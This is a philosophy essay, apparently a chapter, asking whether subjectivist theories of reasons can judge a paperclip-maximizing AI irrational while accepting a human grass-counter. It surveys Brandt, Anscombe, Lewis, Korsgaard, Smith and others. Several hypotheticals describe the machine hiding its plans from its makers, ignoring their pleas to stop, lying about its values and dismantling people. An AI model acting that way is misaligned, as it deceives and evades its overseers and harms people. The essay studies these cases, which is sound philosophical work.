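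This is probably a problem with the test, because in some cases a desire's survival shows only that it is hard to change. Sennett points out that an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends, and still can't control his drinking, may have a desire that is rational by Brandt's definition. So may a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the danger. Brandt accepted that some desires resist every fact because people learned them so firmly when they were young, and that his definition counts these desires as rational, but Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake.

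The problem gets worse if we compare two paperclip machines. The designers of the first keep its goal in a part of the program that nothing it learns can affect. In the second, a single network holds both its beliefs and its desires, and it happens that reading enough first-hand accounts of grief would gradually weaken its desire for paperclips. Today both machines want the same thing and know the same facts. Yet by Brandt's test, the first machine's aim is rational and the second's is irrational. The designers could make the second machine's aim rational by sealing off its goal too, but it would be very odd if an agent could become more rational by becoming harder to influence.

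Whether information would change a machine's aim is a causal question about how the machine works. We can stipulate the answer for an imaginary machine, but we would have to investigate an actual one. Piper notes that if Brandt had asked whether reflection *will* diminish a desire, and not whether it *would*, we would have to wait and see before calling any desire irrational. Brandt's test also excludes rewards and punishments, so further training that rewarded the machine for leaving the ore in the ground would not count, even if it removed the aim completely.

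Information can change people's desires, but so can drugs and conditioning. Sennett asks why a change caused by information should tell us more about whether the desire was rational. There is a good answer for beliefs, because they are supposed to be sensitive to the facts, but Sennett doubts that Brandt has an equally good answer for desires. If there isn't one, then even the machine that lost interest in paperclips after reading about grief may not have been irrational before. The reading could have weakened its desire as a drug might.

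One alternative Sennett suggests is to sort desires into three groups. Desires that facts would change are irrational, desires that facts would create or strengthen are rational, and desires that facts can't affect are non-rational. The sealed machine's aim would then be non-rational, which seems better than calling it rational for passing the test. But a human desire to count grass would also be non-rational if no fact could strengthen or weaken it. The parity argument concludes only that the machine is *not irrational*, so this sorting doesn't affect that conclusion.

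A more ambitious repair would consider why the desire survives Brandt's test. Piper distinguishes a "democratic" reading of Brandt, on which surviving for any reason makes a desire rational, from an "elite" reading, on which a desire survives because the person recognizes that it is rational. On the elite reading, stubbornness would not be enough, and the machine would have to see something about paperclips that made them worth wanting. But this requires a standard of rational desire that is independent of the test. The grass-counter would have to meet that standard too, so adopting the elite reading to reject the machine may mean rejecting him as well.

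### Why correct desires at all?

If tests like Brandt's are so easy to pass for the wrong reasons, we can ask why subjectivists idealize desires at all. David Enoch argued in a 2005 paper that they have no good reason to. He compared idealizing desires to changing a watch's battery. We change the battery because there is a correct time and we want the watch to show it. If the correct time were simply whatever the watch showed, a new battery would be no improvement. Similarly, if my desires determine what is good for me, it is unclear what improving them would achieve, unless there are independent facts about what is good.

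Sobel replies that there are independent facts, but they are about what the options are like. A woman, for example, may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In one sense she wants the marriage she falsely imagines, not the marriage as it would actually be. Sobel also compares idealization with a careful ice cream tasting. The organizers may have people cleanse their palates between flavours without having any idea which flavour ought to win. Sobel's paper is about well-being, but he thinks the same reply works for reasons.

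The paperclip maximizer does very well by this standard, because it knows exactly what paperclips are and wants them as they are. It may still fall short, though, because Sobel describes the desires that count in two ways, as ones that accurate information creates or sustains, and as ones that are responsive to the true nature of their object. Accurate information sustains the machine's desire in the sense that the machine still has the desire once it is informed. But if it would have wanted paperclips whatever they had turned out to be like, its desire isn't very responsive to their nature.

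A subjectivist could fault the machine because it would want paperclips whatever it learned about them. She would then also have to fault a grass-counter who would keep counting whatever he learned about grass, and arguably a mother who would love her child however the child turned out. The mother's case makes it doubtful that a desire is irrational just because it is unconditional.

Sobel's rationale also limits what a subjectivist can add to the idealization. It supports requiring accurate information, but not full empathy, a requirement the paperclip maximizer would presumably fail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why an idealized agent should be empathetic, or should deliberate calmly, if no independent truth about value favours these conditions. He suspects that conditions beyond full information bring in value judgements that we can justify only by appealing to the agent's own attitudes.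 Neither the machine nor the ideally coherent Caligula wants to be more empathetic. If we added empathy to get the verdicts we wanted, Enoch would be right to accuse us of rigging the procedure.

Carlsmith also contrasts people with a simple kind of paperclip maximizer whose goal is written in a particular slot in its program. We can find out what this machine values by reading the slot, without idealizing the machine. Humans have no such slot. Our values, beliefs and habits are tangled together, and idealization is supposed to make them coherent, but different ways of idealizing may lead to different results. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. It is unclear whether a fully informed version of you should have read it, since you might call its effect brainwashing beforehand and insight afterwards. Your later approval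 doesn't help much to settle this, because someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might also say that he had seen the light.

This reverses the worry about having only one aim. An ordinary grass-counter who reflected for a thousand years might go back to his lawns or might become the most sociable man in the park, depending on what he read and whom he met first. There may be no single answer to whether his counting survives idealization. For the machine with the slot there is an answer. A subjectivist should therefore be *more* confident about what this machine has reason to do than about what an actual eccentric does. (A machine that learned its aim in training might be less tidy. It may never have settled whether a plastic paperclip counts, or one that is too small to hold paper, and then its aim would need some interpreting too.)

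Carlsmith concludes that people sometimes have to choose which of their possible selves to follow, because no hypothetical self has the authority to choose for them. The machine with the slot has no such choice to make, but neither does the coherent eccentric, who has also settled what he cares about. If an agent must still be able to decide what to care about in order to be rational, that requirement excludes both of them.

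### What we add to the story

Most readers probably add details to the grass-counter's life without noticing, as they do with Caligula's. They may imagine that he gets bored on wet afternoons, or sometimes wonders whether he should have married. The story of the paperclip maximizer doesn't prompt them to imagine a life like this.

We can test how much these additions matter by taking them away from the man. He now feels nothing when he counts, is never bored, has never wondered about doing something else, and doesn't remember how he started. He still arranges everything else so that he can go on counting. He is as coherent as before, but many people who accepted the original man would probably hesitate over this one. We can also give the additions to the machine, so that it is delighted by every new paperclip, gets impatient with cheap wire, and thinks fondly of its first factory. Its aim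 hasn't changed, but it is easier to sympathize with. If people do react this way, part of what we accept in the human case is a psychology that we added ourselves.

Some of that psychology is evidence of what a person wants. A man who is sometimes bored with counting but carries on has had reason to consider stopping, which makes it more believable that counting is what he wants most. The machine can also consider alternatives, in far more detail, but it judges them all by the number of paperclips. Boredom and doubt would be reassuring in a person because people often deceive themselves about what they want, but that gives us no reason to require them of an agent whose aim we already know.

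The man's pleasure is harder to set aside. If he counts grass because he enjoys it, his final end may be enjoyment, with counting only a means to it. Rawls's description allows this reading. But then the man, like Indy, wants what most people want, and accepting him as rational gives us little reason to accept an agent whose final end is itself bizarre. For a fair comparison with the machine, the man must want to count grass for its own sake, and still want to if he stopped enjoying it. Someone who can't accept this man as rational may have only ever accepted eccentric ways of finding enjoyment, not eccentric final ends.

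## Could a paperclip maximizer want or value anything?

The parity argument compares two agents that have aims, and a critic can reject the comparison by denying that the machine has any. On this view, the paperclip maximizer is a thermostat with an enormous range of actions. It is neither rational nor irrational, because it has no standpoint, meaning a point of view from which some things matter and others don't. The grass-counter does have a standpoint, so he can be right or wrong by his own standards.

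Subjectivists may find this verdict attractive, since they could still accept the grass-counter as rational without having to call a machine rational for dismantling the planet. Whether they can do so depends on what it takes to want something.

### Thin and thick accounts of wanting

On a thin account, wanting something is just being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) quote a version of this account from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Suppose the paperclip maximizer believes there is scrap steel at the docks and sends lorries to fetch it, but someone else has already taken the steel. The trip yields no paperclips, but it would have if the belief had been true, so it still counts as the behaviour of something that wants paperclips.

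By this account the maximizer wants paperclips almost by definition, but thicker accounts require more. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, contrasts the thin sense of "desire" with one on which the thing desired must evoke some positive feeling, at least in the right conditions. Someone who visits a disagreeable uncle purely out of duty wants to go in the thin sense, since he gets into the car, but he has no positive feeling about going. Other thick accounts require the agent to see something good in what it wants, whether or not it feels anything. The usual description of the maximizer doesn't settle whether it meets either requirement.

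### A saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what for, he replies that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. We would then try to find out what he sees in it. Perhaps the mud symbolizes something, or he finds it delightful. If he rejects every suggestion and insists that nothing about the mud strikes him as desirable, Anscombe thinks we no longer understand what he means by "want".

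*Intention* also gives her general condition, which *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes. A person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and that good must be one of the real forms of good. He can still be mistaken about whether the thing he wants has that good. A man who believes that mud will cure his arthritis wants it intelligibly, because health is a real good and he is wrong only about what mud does.

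Anscombe's point is that the man hasn't yet told us enough to count as wanting the mud. An objectivist, by contrast, might say that he does want it but has no good reason to.

The grass-counter can easily answer her because he enjoys counting. Caligula can too, because fun is a real form of good, even though his way of getting it is vile. The maximizer seems to have no answer. It knows that paperclips hold papers together, but it would want just as many if there were no paper left. If it replies that there will be more paperclips, it only repeats what it is supposed to want.

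But a man who would keep counting blades of grass even if he stopped enjoying it can say only that he will have counted more blades, which is no better a reason than the machine has for making paperclips.

A subjectivist could reply that explanations have to stop somewhere. We don't ask people what is desirable about pleasure, perhaps only because nearly everyone wants it. If so, wanting mud for its own sake is unfamiliar but still intelligible. This may be a good reply to Anscombe, but it works equally well for paperclips and grass.

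### The man who turns on radios

In 1993, Warren Quinn described a related case, which Mogensen retells. A man is disposed to turn on any radio he learns is off. He doesn't enjoy it and doesn't think anything good will come of it. By the thin account, he wants radios to be on. Quinn accepted that the disposition may help explain what causes the man to turn on a particular radio, but denied that it makes doing so sensible.

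We can imagine a cleverer version of the man, who learns to pick locks so that he can reach the radios in empty houses, takes a second job to pay for batteries, and moves to a city with more radios. His behaviour is clearly not a reflex, but his skill at getting to radios doesn't help us see the point of having them on. If the maximizer has only a disposition to increase the number of paperclips, then its capability, however great, doesn't help us see the point of having more paperclips either.

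Quinn thought the man lacks a belief that what he is driven to do is good. The philosopher Declan Smithies thinks he lacks a disposition to feel drawn to turning radios on. Mogensen thinks either the belief or the disposition would be enough to make the behaviour sensible, and some human compulsions suggest he is right at least about the disposition. Someone who checks the cooker five times before leaving the house may see no good in the fifth check, but it is understandable because he feels anxious until he has done it.

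So a machine that was delighted by every new paperclip would have something that the radio man lacks, and so would a machine that felt nothing but judged paperclips to be worth making. It is harder to say what would count as a machine making such a judgment. Mogensen discusses one answer, Allan Gibbard's view that thinking an act rational means accepting a norm that permits it. Accepting a norm is, roughly, tending to act on it and being disposed to avow it sincerely in discussion. Neither seems to require feeling. The maximizer would certainly act on a norm in favour of making paperclips. But it would say whatever it expected to increase their number, even that it no longer valued them, so we could learn little from what it avowed.

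A human grass-counter who feels nothing when he counts and doesn't think counting is worthwhile is like Quinn's radio man. Subjectivists who think that any disposition to pursue something gives a reason to pursue it have to say that both men have reasons. Street doesn't have to say this, because on her theory reasons depend on judgments about reasons, and neither man judges that he has one. But that also means she can't defend this grass-counter as a man who acts on his own values.

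### Making sense of Karl

Donald Davidson and David Lewis thought that what a creature wants depends on which interpretation makes the best overall sense of it. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including how he moves and what he has been through, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes and desires.

Two of his principles matter most here. Under the Principle of Charity, we should interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, which we would judge to be roughly what we believe and desire, or would believe and desire in his place. Under the Rationalization Principle, the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to state this using expected utility, so that Karl's action should have the best expected outcome of any available to him,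 according to those beliefs and desires.

Charity makes it hard to interpret a machine as wanting only paperclips, because we don't want paperclips for their own sake and can barely imagine doing so. We should therefore look for a more familiar interpretation. Perhaps the machine wants to please its makers and falsely believes that they would like as many paperclips as possible. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott quotes Lewis's later remark that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible", and a bedrock craving for paperclips presumably would be too.

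Davidson held the stronger view that we can understand a creature's thoughts only against a background of shared beliefs and values, and that a creature we could not in principle understand in this way has no thoughts. The maximizer shares many of our beliefs, about steel and lorries and what people will do when frightened. It also prefers a working furnace to a broken one. But it shares none of our final ends, and it is unclear whether agreement about means would be enough for Davidson. If it isn't, it is also doubtful that Heathwood's grass-counter, who wants only to count and has no other liking behind that want, has thoughts.

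Lewis's theory is more favourable to the machine, because other considerations can outweigh its presumption against strange desires. As Elliott explains it, an interpretation must above all fit how the agent is disposed to behave. In Lewis's simplified model, an interpretation consists of the agent's probabilities, *P*, and a function *U* that gives the value the agent places on each way the world might be. The interpretation fits if, for any evidence *e*, an agent who received *e* would do what has the highest expected value according to *U* and the revised probabilities *P*( · | *e*). Presumptions about what it is reasonable to want mainly help choose between interpretations that fit equally well.

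A long record of planning is therefore strong evidence of what the machine wants. Suppose its makers beg it to stop, and it hides its plans and carries on. We could still say that it wants to please them if we added that it thinks they are lying, but we would have to add another odd belief each time it ignored their sealed diaries, their tears and finally their deaths. Suppose it also gives up power and its own survival whenever doing so leads to more paperclips, and eventually turns its own casing into paperclips. Then a desire for power or survival doesn't explain its behavior either. The simplest interpretation that fits all of this is that it wants paperclips.

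We can't rule out one rival interpretation by watching the machine. On this interpretation, it wants people to be happy and is certain that the total amount of happiness always equals the number of paperclips. Since no evidence could shift this certainty, the machine would rank every option exactly as a paperclip maximizer does. Charity doesn't clearly favour this interpretation, because Lewis's presumptions cover beliefs as well as desires, and it gives the machine an insane belief along with the good desire. Ascribing a desire for paperclips leaves only one oddity in a mind that otherwise learns very well from evidence.

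We can also explain how the machine acquired that oddity. Lewis accepted that training can change a person's basic values, for instance by teaching him to like raw eel, and said that we should make allowances for this. He was thinking of how people are brought up, but the same point seems to apply to a machine whose developers rewarded it for making paperclips.

Lewis later revised his account in a way that might separate the two cases. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he argued that we should interpret an unusual individual by first interpreting his kind. He compared Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. If, in calculators of that model, a hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17, it means the same in the faulty one, even if the fault stops the state from having its usual effects. A man who behaved erratically could likewise want to count grass because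 he was in the state that amounts to wanting this in human beings generally.

A unique machine has no such kind, but Lewis thought that a unique being should be interpreted on its own, and a unique maximizer fits the role of wanting paperclips very well. A mass-produced maximizer is a more complicated case. If it were the one faulty copy of an office assistant, and were in the state that in every other copy amounts to wanting to be helpful, it might want to be helpful even while it turned the office into paperclips.

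### Do existing AI systems want anything?

Philosophers have begun to ask this about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that these models represent the world. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without including the rules or a picture of the board. A separate program could then work out from the model's internal activity whether each square held a black piece, a white piece or no piece, with an error rate of 1.7%.

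But a system can represent a board without wanting to win, and they regard it as an open question whether language models have desires. The best evidence for such desires comes from agents that write software, which split a large task into parts, test their work and try again when a plan fails. The evidence against is that a user sets the agent's goal, each session begins without memory of the last, and small changes in wording can produce very different behaviour. They consider the replies that every session creates a new agent with its own desires, and that the changes in behaviour all serve a stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

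These doubts about current systems don't apply to the paperclip maximizer. It keeps one goal for as long as it exists, and no change of wording would affect that goal.

There is also a dispute about where to look for desires. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that attempts to find states like beliefs and desires inside a model are too fragile, and that we should start from what models do. For the maximizer, the two approaches would probably lead to the same conclusion, at least if its goal is in a readable part of its program.

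But even if we are confident that a paperclip maximizer could want things, it might want them only in the thin sense. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends ascribing beliefs and desires to language models under certain conditions, if we understand these states in undemanding terms, but recommends more caution about consciousness. A critic who thinks that the radio man has no reason to turn on radios could accept this and still deny that anything matters to the machine.

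### Artemis and the Vulcans

The critic may be relying on the argument that a machine that feels nothing can't be better or worse off, so nothing matters from its point of view, and so it has no standpoint. Mogensen accepts something close to the first step and gives a reason to doubt the rest.

Mogensen argues that what is good for someone has to resonate with them, so nothing could be good or bad for an agent that can't be moved by anything. One of his examples is Stan, a lawyer who thrives on the noise of the city but sincerely believes that small-town life would be best for him. Whenever he visits a small town, he is glum and can hardly get out of bed. Mogensen thinks Stan is wrong about what is good for him, even though his beliefs are coherent and he knows what small-town life is like.

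Rawls said that counting grass is good for the man who enjoys it, but if Mogensen is right, making paperclips can't be good for a machine without feelings.

But an agent can care about things other than its own good. Mogensen imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, forms reasonably accurate judgments about what is worthwhile, and acts on them, but the description doesn't require her to feel anything. He argues that she governs her own life and that we could wrong her by interfering, even if we couldn't harm her. After all, it is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even if her reasons for avoiding meat have nothing to do with her welfare.

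Mogensen also borrows David Chalmers's example of Vulcans, conscious beings with intellectual and moral goals who never feel pleasure or pain. Killing any number of them to give a hamster a juicy berry seems monstrous. He thinks this is because the Vulcans are autonomous, and that autonomy can merit respect even in an agent for whom nothing is good or bad.

By stipulation, Artemis's judgments about what is worthwhile are fairly reliable, and she isn't driven by implanted values that she can't shed. An objectivist would say that the maximizer fails the first condition, and it probably fails the second if its designers prevented it from changing its goal. But Mogensen offers these conditions only as sufficient for autonomy, so failing them doesn't prove that the maximizer lacks it. We can also accept that Artemis has a standpoint without deciding whether a paperclip maximizer deserves any respect.

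A critic could object instead that the machine, unlike the Vulcans, may not be conscious. Mogensen takes this seriously and finds it plausible, for example, that seeing snow in the garden justifies the belief that it has snowed partly because of what the experience is like. If rational belief generally depends on conscious experience, an agent without any might be unable to govern itself rationally. But this objection would apply to any unconscious machine, whatever its goals, and nothing in the description of the paperclip maximizer settles whether it is conscious.

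### What must the human eccentric have?

A subjectivist who says the machine is neither rational nor irrational must explain what gives the human eccentric a standpoint. She can't point to his tendency to pursue his aim, because the machine has that too. The table compares having this tendency with two more demanding requirements.

| Agent | Tends to pursue the aim | Has feelings about it | Judges it worthwhile |
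| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man who enjoys counting and values it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Man who counts without feeling or approval | Yes | No | No |
| Machine that values paperclips but feels nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Machine that only tends to make paperclips | Yes | No | No |

If she says that having a standpoint requires feeling, she can exclude both machines in the table, but she must also say that nothing matters to an unfeeling Vulcan who has spent a century trying to prove a theorem. She would still have to accept a machine that took delight in its paperclips. If she instead requires a judgment that the aim is worthwhile, which is closest to Street's theory, the machine that values paperclips also has a standpoint.

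She could require membership of the human species, but she would need to explain why that matters when reasons are supposed to depend on an agent's own attitudes. (Some philosophers look instead to norms that they think bind every agent.)

The verdict is most convincing for the machine that only tends to make paperclips. But then she can't defend the man who counts blades of grass without feeling or approval. Suppose he hates the cold and stands in a park in January, counting. The cold matters to him, so he has a standpoint after all, and from it he has a reason to go indoors and none to stay. He is therefore irrational by his own standards, and the machine isn't, because nothing matters to it.

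## Can a subjectivist accept the person and reject the machine?

Suppose from now on that the machine does value paperclips and so has a standpoint. A subjectivist who still wants to call it irrational needs a theory that requires more of an agent's standpoint than Street's does. Several philosophers have offered one, including constitutivists, who hold that some norms or ends bind every agent because they are part of what it is to be an agent.

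Her theory must also imply that the grass-counter is rational. If it implies that both agents are irrational, it refutes the first step of the parity argument, but it doesn't show that the machine differs from the man.

### From valuing anything to valuing humanity

Christine Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) runs roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. While they are reflecting, they can't go ahead without an answer.
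2. The answer depends on what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which someone values herself, such as being a nurse or somebody's friend.
3. Nobody has to keep any particular identity of this kind, but everyone needs some. That need comes from being a reflective agent, and not from being a nurse.
4. So anyone who treats her identities as sources of reasons must also value the reflective agency that makes her need them. Korsgaard calls this her humanity.
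5. Reasons are public, in the sense that nobody can treat her own humanity as a source of reasons while ignoring everyone else's. So she must value humanity in others too.

"Humanity" here means the capacity to choose ends reflectively, so a machine could have it. If the argument works, a reflective paperclip maximizer is committed by its own outlook to valuing the people it would turn into paperclips. Heathwood's man, who cares only about counting grass, makes the same mistake as the machine. A grass-counter who respects other people makes no mistake, and neither would a machine that respected everyone and made its paperclips out of scrap.

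The maximizer could reject step 4. It might regard its ability to reflect as a tool for making paperclips, and it would melt itself down if that produced more of them. Korsgaard thinks that our ends matter because we choose them, and that whatever does the choosing must therefore matter too. The maximizer might think that paperclips matter whether or not anyone chooses them. That view may be false, but it is coherent, and a man could think the same about counting grass.

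It could also resist the argument at step 5. Korsgaard points out that when someone torments a stranger, the stranger can ask the tormentor how he would like the same done to him, and the tormentor then has to see the stranger's objection as a reason. If we asked the maximizer how it would like being melted down, its answer would depend on how many paperclips this would yield. Gibbard originally used the coherent Caligula to make a similar objection to Korsgaard.

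Step 1 of Korsgaard's argument would not apply to a maximizer that couldn't step back from its aim at all. The argument would then give us no grounds for calling the maximizer irrational, just as it gives us none for calling a shark irrational.

### Would fully rational agents agree?

In 1994, Michael Smith proposed that something is desirable in itself only if everyone would want it once their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Such people would know which means lead to which ends, and their desires would form a coherent and unified set. Smith expected them all to want people to flourish, or to be treated with equal respect. He also expected them to share some version of the desire to satisfy whatever desires one happens to have, which would allow for counting grass.

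Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that "everyone" had to mean every possible being. If all actual people wanted only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and different things would be desirable among beings who all wanted something else.

The maximizer is one of these possible beings, so a subjectivist can't simply leave it out. If it could be immune to criticism and still want only paperclips, ideal agents would not all agree, so nothing would be desirable in itself for anyone. The grass-counter would also escape criticism and, like us, would have no reason of this kind to value friendship.

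Smith now thinks the argument for agreement failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who carefully consider each other's premises and still have different basic moral views and different desires. We would already need to know what is desirable to say which of them has reasoned badly. In 1994 he blamed such disagreements on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he admits he couldn't say what counted as either without assuming the answer. The maximizer would start from premises much further from Shinger's than Shcanlon's are, so there is even less reason to expect it to come to share Shinger's views.

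### Helping and not interfering

Smith's later theory, in *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (2013), starts from what makes something a good agent. Smith compares agents with toasters. We can tell a good toaster from a bad one because we know what toasters do. Agents find out about the world and satisfy their final desires in it, so an ideal agent would be extremely good at both in a wide range of circumstances. On this theory, you have reason to want whatever an ideal version of you would want.

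These two abilities can conflict. Suppose the grass-counter has a final desire to believe that he has counted every blade in the park. To be sure of satisfying that desire, he has to believe it whether or not it is true. To know the world, he has to believe it only if it is true. Smith concludes that Hume's picture of an ideal agent, who can want anything at all, contains a contradiction. His argument continues in four steps:

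1. We can remove the conflict by giving the ideal agent a dominant desire not to interfere with its own capacity for knowledge. "Dominant" means that it overrides any desires that aren't part of being ideal.
2. An agent that sabotages its later self is no better than one that sabotages itself now. So the ideal agent also wants not to interfere with its capacities later on, and wants to make sure that it still has them.
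3. The same goes for its capacity to satisfy its desires.
4. Other agents' capacities also depend on what it does now, so it must want to protect theirs as well.

Leffler (2019) reconstructs the argument in *The Constitution of Constitutivism* and says its last step relies on treating like cases alike. If the argument succeeds, every agent has reason to help others keep and use their rational capacities and not to interfere with them.

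Smith applies this to all possible reflective agents, not only human ones. Sharks and babies are exempt because they can't grasp that ignoring a reason leaves them open to criticism, but a highly capable maximizer presumably can. By dismantling everyone, it does about as badly as possible at helping and not interfering. The grass-counter may keep counting as long as he would stop to pull a drowning swimmer out of the pond. If counting is all he cares about, he won't stop, and he falls short in the same way as the machine.

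But ideal agents may not need these extra desires. Leffler points out that an agent could instead stay coherent by following a principle of rationality that forbids wishful thinking, or by being unable to believe things against the evidence. Someone could build a maximizer like that. Knowing the world wouldn't conflict with getting what it wants, so it wouldn't need a further desire to settle the conflict.

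Step 4 is also doubtful. The maximizer protects its own future abilities because it will use them to make paperclips. Most other agents won't use theirs that way, so from its point of view the cases aren't alike. It could apply one rule to everyone, itself included, by protecting abilities only to the extent that doing so leads to more paperclips. Smith would reply that an ideal agent protects these abilities for their own sake, but that claim depends on the first two steps.

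Even if the whole argument works, its conclusion is a little weaker than "the maximizer is irrational". Smith says that an agent can be subject to reasoned criticism without being irrational in the ordinary sense. The maximizer would be very bad as an agent, much as a toaster that burns everything is very bad as a toaster.

### Reasons that any desire would explain

Mark Schroeder tries to derive shared reasons from desires without idealizing the desires. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), he describes two people who hear that there will be dancing at a party. This is a reason for Ronnie to go, because he likes dancing, but not for Bradley, who can't stand it. On Schroeder's theory, a fact is a reason for you to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote something you desire. An action promotes a desire if it makes you even slightly more likely to get what you want.

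Ronnie's reason disappears if he stops liking dancing, but other reasons might be harder to lose. Suppose Katie needs help, and helping her would promote any desire a person could have. Then everyone would have a reason to help her. Each person's reason would still depend on having some desire, but nobody could lose it by wanting something else.

The idea is plausible for reasons to have true beliefs, since true beliefs help with almost any project. Extending it to helping Katie requires a connection between helping her and every possible aim. Perhaps she knows of a lawn the grass-counter has missed, or could introduce the maximizer to a steel supplier. These connections are very weak, but Schroeder denies that this makes the reasons weak. He thinks the weight of a reason depends on how much weight it is correct to give it in deliberation, not on how strong the desire is or how much the action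 promotes it.

But some desires may give an agent no reason to help Katie. An agent whose only desire was that nobody ever help her would have no such reason, and neither would a maximizer that was certain she could contribute nothing to paperclip production.

An ordinary eccentric is safer because he has hundreds of desires, and helping Katie will probably promote at least one of them. He has more reasons than the machine only because he wants more things. If Heathwood's man is sure that Katie can't help with the counting, he has no more reason to help her than the maximizer does.

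### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard and Smith both derive reasons from what it takes to be an agent, or to be a good one. In 2006, David Enoch objected that this doesn't explain why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", a being that lacks whatever is essential to agency but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. If we tell a shmagent that it won't count as an agent unless it values humanity, it can ask why it should care.

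Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency Revisited*, compares the shmagent to someone who likes arranging chess pieces because they look nice. We might tell him that a move is against the rules and that he won't be playing chess if he makes it, but he can reasonably make it anyway. A constitutivist might look for a separate reason to be an agent, but that reason could not come from the nature of agency, so agency would no longer explain all our reasons.

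David Velleman replies that the shmagent does care. On his version of constitutivism, agents by their nature try to act in ways that make sense to them, and anyone who demands a reason is already trying to do that. Enoch answers that caring about something doesn't show that you should. The national anthem and the local team's wins move him, for example, but he thinks neither should move him.

Luca Ferrero offers another reply to the objection in *Constitutivism and Inescapable Agency* (2009), arguing that there is no standpoint outside agency from which a shmagent could ask its question. Enoch responds with the example of a philosopher who argues in a paper that writing papers is ruining philosophy. Her position is awkward, but her arguments might still be good, and philosophers who write papers would still have to answer them.

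Velleman also thinks that the shmagent's question may be incomplete. "How can I play well?" has no answer until we know which game the speaker means, and he thinks "What do I have reason to do?" has no answer until we know whether the speaker wants reasons for agents or for shmagents. Enoch says that the second question doesn't sound incomplete. He thinks this is good evidence that it makes sense as it stands, and that Velleman hasn't given enough reason to doubt it.

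The reply in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* seems better to me than any of these, because it grants that there may be no reason to be an agent. The nature of agency could still give agents real reasons, just as a man can have duties to his daughter even if he had no good reason to become a father.

### What if a machine asks?

These replies are weaker when the speaker is a machine built differently from us. Enoch accepts that humans can stop being agents only by falling asleep or dying. But engineers might build a real shmagent. It would be false to tell this machine that it already cares, and the machine would be in the position that Ferrero says nobody can be in.

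Enoch probably wouldn't think this made his objection any stronger. He says the problem is one for us, and that it doesn't matter whether anyone like the shmagent exists. That seems right about our own reasons. But we are asking whether we can criticize the machine, and for that it matters a great deal whether it is an agent.

If the norms bind agents because they are agents, they don't bind a shmagent, so a shmagent that makes paperclips isn't irrational by these norms. Even the reply I found best would not help the subjectivist here. It explains how the man could have a reason he can't disown, but it gives the machine no such reason.

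*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that the norms of agency don't apply to any system built to optimize. On this view, such a system can produce the language of commitment without being able to commit to anything, just as a recording of a witness can repeat the testimony without testifying. The evidence includes these systems' failures in new situations and when people deliberately try to trip them up. People fail in these conditions too, so the failures alone don't seem to settle the matter. But if the conclusion is correct, a maximizer of this kind hasn't broken any norms of agency, because none apply to it.

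This leaves the constitutivist with an awkward choice. For Smith, an agent is anything whose behaviour is complex enough for us to explain by its beliefs and desires. The maximizer easily qualifies, but deriving moral reasons from this definition requires the disputed steps about other people's capacities. If the constitutivist instead says that caring about others is part of agency, moral reasons are easier to derive, but then the maximizer isn't an agent, and a coherent Caligula might not be one either.

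*Formalism and constitutivism in Kantian practical philosophy* (2019) argues that replying to Enoch by saying that we can't escape agency may leave us alienated from moral norms, since it doesn't explain how these norms relate to our particular ends. Most people at least have some ends that moral norms could help with, such as living among friends. The maximizer has only one end, so it would experience moral norms (if it experienced anything) as a limit on how many paperclips it could make.

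### Does a staple count?

Petersen (2016) suggests in *Superintelligence as superethical* that a superintelligent machine might reason its way out of the paperclip goal. The instruction to maximize paperclips doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that would snap as soon as anyone used them. Designers couldn't settle every such question beforehand, so the machine would have to work out what its goal was.

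This looks impossible at first. If the machine revises its goal to meet some further standard, then meeting that standard was its real goal all along. If it has no further standard, the revision is arbitrary. Petersen thinks that coherence solves the problem, because it can guide the machine's reasoning without being a goal itself. For example, coherence rules out a goal that both requires and forbids very small paperclips. He then argues that coherence takes the machine much further:

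1. A coherent plan has to fit with the goals of the agent's later self. The woman in one of Street's examples, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on the anaesthetic, may have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital.
2. A machine that can copy itself has no sharp line between its later self and its descendants, so its plans should fit with theirs too.
3. The machine is itself a kind of descendant of its designers, so their goals help determine what its own goal is. They wanted paperclips that people could use, and this requires people, and some paper.
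4. The designers in turn got their goals partly from others, and there is no sharp line here either. So the machine ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is simply what ethical reasoning is.

Step 3 seems the weakest to me. A man may know that his parents had him so that somebody would take over the farm. This may explain much of his upbringing, but it doesn't follow that running the farm is his goal, even if he is still deciding what to do with his life. Similarly, the machine could learn exactly what its designers wanted and treat this as a fact about them. Step 4 is also hard to accept, because an agent can make a set of conflicting goals coherent by ignoring most of them.

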